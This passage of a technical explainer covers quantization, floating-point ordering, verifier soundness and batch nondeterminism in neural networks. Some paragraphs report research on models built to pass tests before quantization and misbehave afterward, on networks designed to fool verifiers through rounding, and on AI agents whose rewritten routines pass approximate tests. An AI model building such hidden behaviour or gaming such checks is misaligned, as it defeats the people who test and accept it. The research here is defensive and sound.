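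How many numbers share a scale also matters. Suppose the weights in one channel of a convolution (the weights of one of its filters) reach 12.7, while those in another never exceed 0.127. If both channels use a scale of 0.1, every weight in the second becomes −0.1, 0 or 0.1. With its own scale of 0.001, the second channel has 127 steps on each side of zero. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) lists differences of more than 100 times between channels as a common reason simple quantization fails.

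Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* allows a separate scale for each channel of a convolution's weights, but only one scale for each array of activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Four-bit integers have only 16 values, so each scale has to cover fewer weights. NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* requires a separate scale for each block of 64 or 128 weights.

### A decision that flips

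Small rounding errors can add up to a wrong decision. Suppose that a network answers "yes" if a weighted sum of three inputs is positive. The weights are 0.54, −0.26 and −0.26, and all three inputs are 1:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.02 | yes |
| Steps of 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | no |

Each weight moves by 0.04, less than half a step, but all three move down, so the sum falls by 0.12. The rounding changes only decisions that were already close. If the inputs were 1, 0 and 0, the sum would fall from 0.54 to 0.5 and the answer would stay the same.

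### Calibration, and training with rounding

Engineers can read the range of the weights from the trained model, but the range of the activations depends on the inputs. They usually run the network on a small set of sample data and choose the scales from the activations they observe, a step called calibration. If the samples are all daytime photographs, for example, and night images from the fielded camera produce larger activations, the network will clip those activations, and tests on daytime photographs will not reveal the problem.

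Rounding a finished network in this way is called post-training quantization. Nagel and colleagues write that in most cases it is enough to keep an 8-bit network close to its original accuracy. Jacob and colleagues found that it worked well for large networks but significantly reduced the accuracy of small ones.

The alternative is quantization-aware training, in which the network computes with rounded numbers while it learns. The training program keeps an unrounded copy of each weight so it can still make small adjustments. In the example above, training could move both −0.26 weights to −0.24. They would then round to −0.2 instead of −0.3, and the rounded sum would be +0.1, which has the right sign.

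Training usually simulates the chip's rounding with floating-point arithmetic on ordinary hardware, so the finished network can still behave differently on the target chip. Nagel and colleagues say this sometimes happens because the simulation doesn't quantize a layer the way the chip does. Even adding two arrays is hard to simulate accurately, because their scales may differ.

### Why integers are easier to specify

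If a network also computes with integers, its results can be easier to define exactly than those of the original. Jacob and colleagues describe how a chip can run a layer without any floating-point arithmetic. In the three-weight example, the stored weights are 5, −3 and −3, with a scale of 0.1. If the inputs have a scale of 0.01, each 1 becomes 100. Suppose the output has a scale of 0.02 and every zero-point is 0:

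1. The chip multiplies weights by inputs and adds the products in a 32-bit register: 500 − 300 − 300 = −100.
2. It adds the layer's learned offset, also a 32-bit integer, which is 0 here.
3. It converts the sum to the output's scale by multiplying it by 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.05. This gives −5, which stands for −0.1.
4. It clamps the result to the range of an 8-bit number. If the layer ends with a ReLU, the same clamp can turn −5 into 0.

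The order of the additions in step 1 doesn't affect the result unless the register overflows, and a 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 100,000 products of two signed 8-bit numbers. Computed this way, the convolution in the first section would give the same result however the additions were bracketed. *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and Li, 2020) lists consistency across platforms as one reason to use integer networks. Its integer networks performed as well as the floating-point versions and used a quarter of the memory.

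The specification still has to define the rounding in step 3. The chip can't store 0.05 as an integer, so it multiplies by 1,717,986,918 and then shifts the bits to divide by 2^35. For −100 this gives about −4.999999999. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives −5, but dropping the fraction gives −4. Every chip that follows the specified rule must produce the same number.

Google warns that some hardware may deviate slightly from its specification and produce results that are not bit-exact.

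Many "4-bit" networks compute in floating point, not integers. NVIDIA's TensorRT software, for example, supports 4-bit integers only for weights, so the activations stay in another format. It also supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. Networks that use these formats save memory, but their sums can still depend on the order of addition.

### The same accuracy with different answers

Developers usually judge a quantized network by its average accuracy. If quantization makes 50 of a model's right answers on a test wrong and 50 of its wrong answers right, its accuracy stays the same although 100 answers have changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips. They compared six ways of quantizing language models on seven sets of test questions. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.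 Only one method, which kept 8 bits for the weights and 16 for the activations, caused a negligible number of flips.

Gains and losses roughly cancel even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Most models have fewer wrong answers than right ones, but the higher rate of change among the wrong answers can make up for their smaller number.

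A target-recognition network could be 95% accurate both before and after quantization but fail on different images. Engineers who had studied the original's failures and planned around them would have to repeat that work for the quantized version, because the accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether the failures are the same.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for how the margin affects flips. It concerns reward models, which score other models' answers and so decide which of two answers is better. If m is the difference between the two scores and quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of a flip is

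Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie flips half the time, a margin of one σ about 16% of the time, and a margin of two σ about 2%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had margins below two σ. One model changed 2.68% of its decisions while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points.

The formula was less accurate for ordinary language models used as judges. For one, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including many with large margins. A large margin makes a flip less likely but doesn't rule it out.

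Some decisions flip for reasons other than quantization. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures how many flip when engineers only restart the server, change the batch size or switch to another routine for the same calculation. A fair test of quantization has to subtract these flips.

Quantization can also change vision models without much effect on accuracy. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Quantizing them to 4 bits flipped 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%) and barely changed accuracy. But the scores for "yes" and "no" moved toward those the models gave when the researchers replaced the image data with an average, which suggests that the quantized models relied a little less on the picture.

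### Effects on refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but ordinary quality tests don't measure whether quantized models still refuse them. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original model's score or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten percentage points. Five of the nine are below. GPTQ and AWQ are two common methods for rounding weights to 4 bits.

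| Model | Method | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Kadadekar also tested versions in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Refusals changed by less than three points in the versions with roughly 5, 6 or 8 bits per weight, as judged by another language model. A second judge model agreed with about 90% of the first one's labels and confirmed all nine cases, but no people checked them.

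In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) examined three small models more closely and registered the main tests in advance. As a control, Kaya first quantized each model to 8 bits. Most replies changed in wording, and between 3% and 10% changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse, in roughly equal numbers. A single changed reply is therefore poor evidence that quantization has made a model more or less safe.

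At 4 bits, the three models behaved differently:

- Llama 3.2 3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of 400 prompts designed to get around its safety training, down from 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests that were written in a similar style.
- Qwen2.5 3B became less cautious in one setting. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya's own labels gave a larger but much less certain increase.
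- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. Random errors, and the real rounding errors in shuffled order, shifted the first two models by several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the effect, and halving the errors reduced it. The change therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. A popular GGUF format with about 5 bits per weight had no clear effect on either model.

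The two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B, which refused less in Kadadekar's tests and more in Kaya's. They used different prompts and different quantized copies, and Kaya's results show that such details can affect the result. Engineers can't predict the effect from the model's name and the number of bits, so they have to test the exact version that will be fielded.

In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest changing the quantization method instead. Most methods choose the rounding that best reproduces the original network's numbers. Theirs also tries to preserve the behavior that safety training added, and they report that it kept models safer than earlier methods did at 4 bits. Kaya notes that someone can also deliberately build a model that passes its tests before quantization and misbehaves afterwards.

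### Robustness does not improve steadily with more bits

Tests cover only the inputs someone chooses, so researchers have also tried to prove properties of quantized networks. A common one is robustness, which means that no small enough change to an input, such as slightly brighter or darker pixels, can change the network's answer.

One might hope to prove robustness for a precise version and assume that any version with at least a certain number of bits is robust too. The three-weight example shows why this fails. Halving the step is equivalent to adding one bit:

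| Step | Rounded weights | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6, −0.2, −0.2 | +0.2 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.5, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.1 | no |
| 0.05 | 0.55, −0.25, −0.25 | +0.05 | yes |

The coarsest quantized version agrees with the original network, the next one doesn't, and the finest does. Similarly, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) constructed a small network that is robust with one or three bits after the binary point, but not with two.

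They also tested a network with 890 neurons that recognizes handwritten digits. Their tool translates the network's integer arithmetic into a logical formula and asks an SMT solver, the kind of program that checked the seL4 binary, for a small change to the image that makes the network misread it. If no such change exists, the image is robust. For comparison, they used another tool to analyze the original network in exact real numbers. Both analyses finished for 244 images:

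| Bits | Accuracy | Robust | Robust in real numbers but not when quantized | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 8 hours 58 minutes |

The fourth column shows how often a proof about the original network would have given false assurance about the quantized one. At 6 bits, this happened for a quarter of the images. The 6-bit network was so inaccurate that it probably misread many of these images even when they were unaltered. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed that problem, but not the smaller gaps at 7 and 8 bits.

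On average, more bits made the network more robust, but some images that were robust at 7 bits were vulnerable at 9 and 10.

The method also benefits because integer sums can be reordered. Giacobbe and colleagues found that the solver worked faster when they repeatedly split each long sum in half instead of adding from left to right. At 6 bits, this cut the median time from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. With more bits, the left-to-right version never finished within the 16-hour limit.

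Giacobbe and colleagues applied the same method to a network that predicts students' mathematics scores. They looked for the largest difference in predicted score between two students identical except for gender. It was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so, as with the flips in language models, the average did not show the change.

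### How hard exact verification is

A network with 890 neurons is tiny by current standards. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried one with 2,238 neurons, and above 6 bits the solver ran out of time on every image. Henzinger and colleagues asked whether better tools could prevent these timeouts or whether quantized networks are harder to verify in principle.

Verifying a network that computes in exact real numbers is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take a very long time. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe the hardest of these problems are outside NP.

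*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) explains that the result is easy to misread. It applies when the network's original weights and the number of bits are separate parts of the problem and the requirement can refer to individual bits of the output. The number of bits can then be enormous. Writing "1,000,000" takes only seven digits, but a single number with a million bits would fill hundreds of pages, so even writing down a proposed solution could take too long.

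A network already quantized to 8 bits doesn't have this problem. A proposed solution is a single input, and a computer can check whether it breaks the requirement by running the network once. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete in this case, as it is for real numbers. For the more general problem, floating point may be harder than integers, but this is still open.

NP-complete problems can still take impractically long to solve. To reduce the solver's work, Henzinger and colleagues first calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. If a neuron's input always lies between −40 and −3, for example, its ReLU always gives 0, and the solver can ignore the other possibilities. They also use as few bits as possible for each number and avoid repeating similar multiplications.

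On a 6-bit network for handwritten digits, these changes made the median check more than 500 times as fast. When each pixel could change by up to four levels of gray, the share of images the solver could settle rose from 1% to 56%. Most of the improvement came from the calculated ranges, without which the solver settled far fewer images.

A later tool, *QVIP* (2022), instead solves the problem with integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) describes how to train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) deals with attackers who change individual bits of a network.

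### Bounding the difference from the original

All these tools check the quantized network against a requirement such as robustness. *QEBVerif* (2022) instead compares it with the original network, which is closer to translation validation. The two networks' outputs almost never match exactly, so the tool calculates how far apart they can be for a given range of inputs.

In the three-weight example, suppose each input is between 0 and 1. Rounding lowers every weight by 0.04, so the quantized sum is at most 0.12 below the original and never above it. If the original sum is more than 0.12, both networks output "yes", and if it is zero or less, both output "no". Rounding can change the output only when the original sum is between 0 and 0.12, as in the example, where it is 0.02.

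A bound like this lets engineers reuse what they know about the original network wherever its margin is large enough, and concentrate new tests on the close decisions. A useful bound is harder to find for a network with many layers, because each layer's error passes into the next and the calculated bound can become much larger than the actual errors.

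## Why a proof about a network may not cover the deployed network

A verifier for an integer network can analyze the same numbers that the chip will compute. Most verifiers are for floating-point networks, but they usually prove properties of an idealized network that computes in exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, in an order that may be unknown during verification, so it can violate a property proved for the idealized network.

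### What a verifier proves

The usual property is robustness. A network f is robust at an input x if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f gives x′ the same class as x.

If x is an image, this means that no pixel changes by more than ε. Testing cannot cover every image within this limit because there are too many. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and if each may stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, the number of possible images has 375 digits.

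Interval bound propagation deals with all these inputs at once by replacing each number in the network with a range. Suppose that a network has two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

It answers "yes" if the score h1 − h2 is positive. Here the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The method works out these ranges:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
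| x2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Score | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.4 |

The method calculates a lower bound on the score by subtracting the largest h2 from the smallest h1. For ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.4, so the answer is "yes" for every allowed input. For ε = 0.2 the bound is 0 and the proof fails, although the network is robust and its true lowest score is 0.4. The smallest h1 requires x1 to be 0.4 and the largest h2 requires it to be 0.8, but the method ignores that both neurons receive the same x1.

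Interval bound propagation is therefore incomplete, meaning it sometimes fails to prove a true property. Complete verifiers either prove the property or find an input that breaks it. One of them, MIPVerify, translates the network into linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and passes them to a commercial solver, which takes much longer than interval bound propagation.

Both kinds usually read the network from a file in a common exchange format, ONNX, rather than from the program that will run. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX does not formally define its operations. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, without a formula, and refers readers to PyTorch and other software for details of some operations. A working group has begun a stricter version for safety-related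 systems. Until it finishes, even a correct proof about the ONNX file does not show that another program will interpret the file the same way.

### Bounding f and bounding r

Szász and colleagues write f for the theoretical network, which computes in real numbers, and r for the network deployed in an environment E. Suppose that a verifier calculates a lower bound L and an upper bound U for a score. The bounds can be sound in two senses:

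- Theoretical soundness: L ≤ f(x′) ≤ U for every allowed input x′.
- Practical soundness: L ≤ r(x′) ≤ U for every allowed input x′ and every result that E can produce.

A verifier also rounds its own calculations. To be theoretically sound, it can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact result lies between them. Szász and colleagues prove that this does not give practical soundness.

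Suppose a neuron adds the three terms 256, x and −256, where x can be anything from 0.75 to 1, and the network outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds 0.5. Both the verifier and the chip round each result to bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even whole numbers.

| | Verifier: (256 − 256) + x | Chip: (256 + x) − 256 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first operation | 0 | 256 |
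| Final result | 0.75 to 1 | 0 |
| Answer | always "yes" | always "no" |

The verifier's bounds are correct for the exact sum, which is x. But the chip loses x in the first addition, so the deployed network gives the opposite answer for every input in the range.

If the verifier had used the chip's order, it would have rounded 256.75 down to 256 and 257 up to 258. After the subtraction, its range would have been 0 to 2. That range contains the chip's result, so the verifier would correctly have failed to prove "yes".

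Interval analysis with outward rounding therefore remains sound for the deployed network if the verifier performs the operations in the same order as the chip and with no more digits. Ordinary rounding gives a number between the rounded-down and rounded-up values, so each of the chip's intermediate results stays inside the verifier's range. The same argument covers a fused routine that skips a rounding, as long as the order stays the same. It doesn't cover a chip that uses fewer digits than the verifier, so an Nvidia GPU that shortens the inputs of a convolution to 10 fraction bits could break the guarantee even though the program was written in single precision.

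If the order is unknown, the verifier can't try every possibility, because even a sum of 27 terms has trillions of bracketings. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. It takes less computation to widen the range by the largest error that any order could cause, using the formula from the section on silent compiler errors. For 27 products of at most 1 each, this adds less than 0.0001 on either side in single precision, which is too little to affect most decisions. In the bf16 example it adds about 8, and the resulting range of roughly −7 to 9 is useless. The formula applies only to plain sums, so some fast convolution routines, which transform their inputs first, need a separate analysis.

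Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in particular environments, and all of them could be misled. The networks were deliberately malicious, so the result doesn't show how often a proof fails to hold for an honestly trained network. The result matters most when a buyer uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

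### Earlier failures of verified networks

The first demonstrations involved verifiers that were not reliable even for the theoretical network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used honestly trained networks. They took 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 small color photographs and darkened each until MIPVerify could only just prove that the network was robust. Then they searched within the allowed distance for an image that the network misclassified. They did this for five convolution routines available in PyTorch:

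| Routine | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd routine, which is faster than the others but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the successes. All the routines compute the same convolution in theory, so whether the proof held depended on which routine was used, and the verification did not cover that choice.

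Jia and Rinard also tried an incomplete verifier, CROWN, which proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. In these cases, its looser bounds happened to leave enough margin for rounding error, but they don't guarantee it. CROWN also gave wrong results when the researchers designed the network themselves.

Jia and Rinard reject the use of a safety margin, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that such a margin is large enough for a given network. They recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

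The darkened images were artificial, but this was not essential. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed small networks that MIPVerify wrongly declared robust. It made this mistake on their simplest design with all three solvers they tried and at every setting. They point out that a verifier examines only the network's structure, while the person who submits the network may also control the order of addition in the finished product. Very small changes to the weights defeated their attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible. They think verifiers should check the network as a computer runs it, with floating-point numbers and any order of addition. Most verifiers still do not do this, although *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification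 at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) address the problem.

### How other people's requests change an answer

The order of addition can change even if the model, the chip and the software stay the same. A server usually processes several users' requests together, as a batch, and many routines divide their sums differently depending on the batch size. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums. With a small batch, this would leave most cores idle, so the routine splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results.

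Suppose that the sum is 256 + 1 + 1 − 256, again with every result rounded to bf16:

- One core working from left to right gets 256, 256 and finally 0.
- If two cores share the sum, the first computes 256 + 1 and gets 256, and the second computes 1 − 256 and gets −255. Together they give 1.

The exact answer is 2. GPUs usually keep partial sums in 32 bits, so real differences are much smaller, but they arise in the same way.

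In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main reason language models give varying answers even when the program always picks the most probable token. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. Many engineers had blamed timing, because numbers can be added in the order that cores finish, but language models rarely use operations in which that order matters. A server that received the same set of requests would give the same answers, but a user cannot control what other people send.

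The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same until the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the lab used routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

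Answers can also vary when the batch size is fixed. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, got different answers from an Nvidia H100 GPU processing one request at a time. The variation disappeared when they turned off one attention routine. In one run, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, and another token overtook it. These scores are adjacent values in bf16, so the smallest change the format can represent at that magnitude altered the rest of the answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also traces some variation to particular routines that unpack quantized weights.

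### Fixing the order, and what it costs

A routine is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by using one fixed method for every batch size. For matrix multiplication, it always divided up the work the same way. Attention, in which the model combines information from all earlier tokens, needed more care because the sums can be very long. An ordinary routine might divide 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer groups when it is busy. The lab instead fixed the group size, for example at 256, so that 1,000 tokens are always divided into three groups of 256 and one of 232.

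Its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Generating 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention routine. The lab had made little effort to optimize the code, but later measurements also found large slowdowns. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs reproducible results can cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch must then use the slower routines.

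Newer methods are much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast routines are already batch-invariant and that results vary because software switches between them as the load changes. Their system fixes only the settings that depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing reproducible modes. Other methods, including *CoRun* (2026) and BlockLock, pad the computation to keep its shape constant. Qi and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 1% compared with ordinary batching in PyTorch, but their guarantee holds only while the batch size stays fixed.

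Developers adopted the idea within a year. The popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have a reproducible mode, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into the training and inference of its V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels its mode beta, and users have to turn it on. These efforts concern language models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) finds the same dependence on the batch in image-generation programs and says that no comparable fix is known to have been evaluated for them.

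### A proof that inference is reproducible

Batch invariance alone does not make a server reproducible, because the server may also read a long prompt in pieces of varying size or reuse stored results from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference for the whole system. If two requests share the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and starting state for random choices, they must get bit-for-bit identical scores and tokens at every position that both answers reach.

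They tested the production modes with 784 comparisons for each model, varying the batch, how the prompt was divided and how stored results were reused. The table gives the number of exact matches. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention routine.

| System | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
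| SGLang, ordinary mode | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

The mismatches are not necessarily bugs. Gemma 3, for example, is not on vLLM's list of tested models. But an engineer who turned on a "deterministic" mode without checking the model, the attention routine and how the server divides prompts could easily overestimate what the mode guarantees.

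Vosti is an inference program with a two-part, machine-checked proof of determinism. The first part covers the engine that schedules requests and manages stored results, and shows that each request's scores depend only on its own tokens if the GPU routines behave consistently. The second part analyzes the source code of those routines and shows that they perform the same operations in the same order whatever the batch. The engine proof is about 65,000 lines long. Some things are still assumed to be correct without proof, including the compiler for the GPU routines, the GPU itself and the connection between the two parts. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic ones.

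Determinism is a weaker property than semantic preservation. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned zero would satisfy their definition. A compiler bug that gave the same wrong answer every time would satisfy it too. But determinism would help a verifier, because interval analysis needs a fixed order of operations to be sound for the deployed network.

### Are the differences too small to matter?

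An engineer whose target-recognition network is wrong on 5% of images has little reason to worry about the last digit of a sum, provided the network was built in good faith and classifies ordinary images in a single pass. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, the largest margin that rounding and tiny changes to the image overcame was about 0.0003. Few ordinary images come that close to the boundary between two classes, so rounding is unlikely to change the average accuracy noticeably.

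The objection is weaker for models that produce long answers, because each token depends on the ones before it. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, the model's final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). Qi and colleagues saw 2 of 188 function calls change with the shape of the batch. A function call is an instruction that a model sends to another program, so a changed call can lead to a different action. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before answering.

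Small differences can also build up in training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates answers while another recomputes their probabilities to update the model. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs agreed exactly on only 1% to 48% of tokens. In their experiment, ordinary training collapsed but remained stable when the programs' arithmetic matched. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse, which a statistical correction also prevented.

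The objection fails completely against a claim of robustness, because the claim covers every allowed input and a single exception makes it false, however rare such exceptions are in ordinary use. An adversary who can alter the input will look for those exceptions. If the adversary also supplied the network, the difference can be large, since Zombori and colleagues show that a rounding error can switch a network between two completely different behaviors.

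### Is it enough to test the deployed network?

Engineers could also skip the theoretical network and test the finished product on its own hardware. Such tests include every effect of rounding, quantization and compilation, and no proof about the theoretical network can replace them. They are most informative if the deployment environment never changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that repeated runs with the same model and inputs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. A small computer that runs a fixed binary on one camera image at a time could meet these conditions. The test would then perform the same arithmetic as the weapon in the field, which is also the aim of the Air Force's rules on certified configurations.

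Cutting every possible target out of an image and classifying them all in one batch could undo this, because the batch size would then depend on how many objects are in view. The computer might add numbers in a different order for three vehicles in a test than for thirty on a battlefield. Engineers would have to fix the batch size, use batch-invariant routines or repeat the tests at every size that can occur. The problem is harder on a shared server, because the load changes constantly. Anthropic's XLA bug, for instance, appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations.

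Most tests accept an output that is close enough to a reference, but *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) warns that passing such a test does not show that a routine gives identical results for different batches. This is a particular risk when AI agents rewrite routines to make them faster, because an agent can change the order of addition and still pass. Approximate agreement is enough for some purposes. *TAO* (2025), for example, describes a way to check that someone else's computer ran a network correctly, using a separate error limit for each operation.

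Even in a fixed environment, tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. That may be enough to estimate average accuracy, if the test sample resembles what the network will encounter. It is not enough to establish robustness, or to rule out that a network from an untrusted supplier misbehaves only on one secret pattern. Both require a proof that covers the arithmetic the fielded computer performs.

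## Attempts to verify the path from network to machine code

Researchers have proved the correctness of several steps between a trained network and the code that runs it, from rewrites of the graph to the commands that start an accelerator. Each project covers only part of the path. Most treat the network's numbers as exact, so their proofs can rule out a compiler that reads the wrong element of an array but don't cover rounding. Aviation engineers have tried the simpler approach of turning the network into plain C code and treating it much like other flight software.

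### Proving a graph rewrite

XLA's algebraic simplifier replaces parts of a network's graph with equivalents that need less computation. It has 175 rewrite rules, most of which should work for arrays of any size and number of dimensions. XLA's developers rely on unit tests to check the rules, and sometimes limit a rule to the cases they are sure of. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automatically proves such rules correct.

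One of their examples concerns padding, which adds zeros at the start of an array. If a program adds l1 zeros to an array Y and then l2 more, a compiler can add them all at once:

pad(pad(Y, l1), l2) ⇒ pad(Y, l1 + l2), if l1 ≥ 0 and l2 ≥ 0.

TensorRight works out which number each side has at an arbitrary position a:

- On the left, it is Y[a − l1 − l2] if a ≥ l2 and a − l2 ≥ l1, and otherwise 0.
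- On the right, it is Y[a − l1 − l2] if a ≥ l1 + l2, and otherwise 0.

An SMT solver then searches for values of a, l1 and l2 that make the two sides differ, and finds none. The array's size is also a symbol, so the proof holds for every size.

The rule needs its condition because negative padding removes elements. For the array (5, 6, 7), with l1 = −1 and l2 = 1, the left side removes the 5 and then adds a zero, which gives (0, 6, 7). The right side leaves the array unchanged.

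### Reducing the proof to a few cases

A solver can handle arrays of unknown size, but only if the number of dimensions is fixed. Arora and colleagues show that checking one dimension is not enough, using a deliberately wrong rule that passes this check. The left side of the rule keeps the first half of each dimension, rounded up, and the right side keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every element whose indexes, counted from 0, are all at least 1.

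| Input | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| List: 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Table: 1 2 3 / 4 5 6 / 7 8 9 | 1 2 / 4 0 | 1 3 / 7 0 |

The two sides agree for every list but not for tables. To rule out mismatches that appear only with more dimensions, TensorRight calculates how many dimensions it has to check.

For the padding rule, the answer is two. Suppose the rule failed at some position in a three-dimensional array. Whether each side has a zero there depends on two conditions, a ≥ l2 and a ≥ l1 + l2, and each condition must hold in every dimension. Now delete one dimension from the failing example:

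- If a condition holds in all three dimensions, it still holds in the remaining two.
- If it fails in two or three dimensions, it still fails whichever one is deleted.
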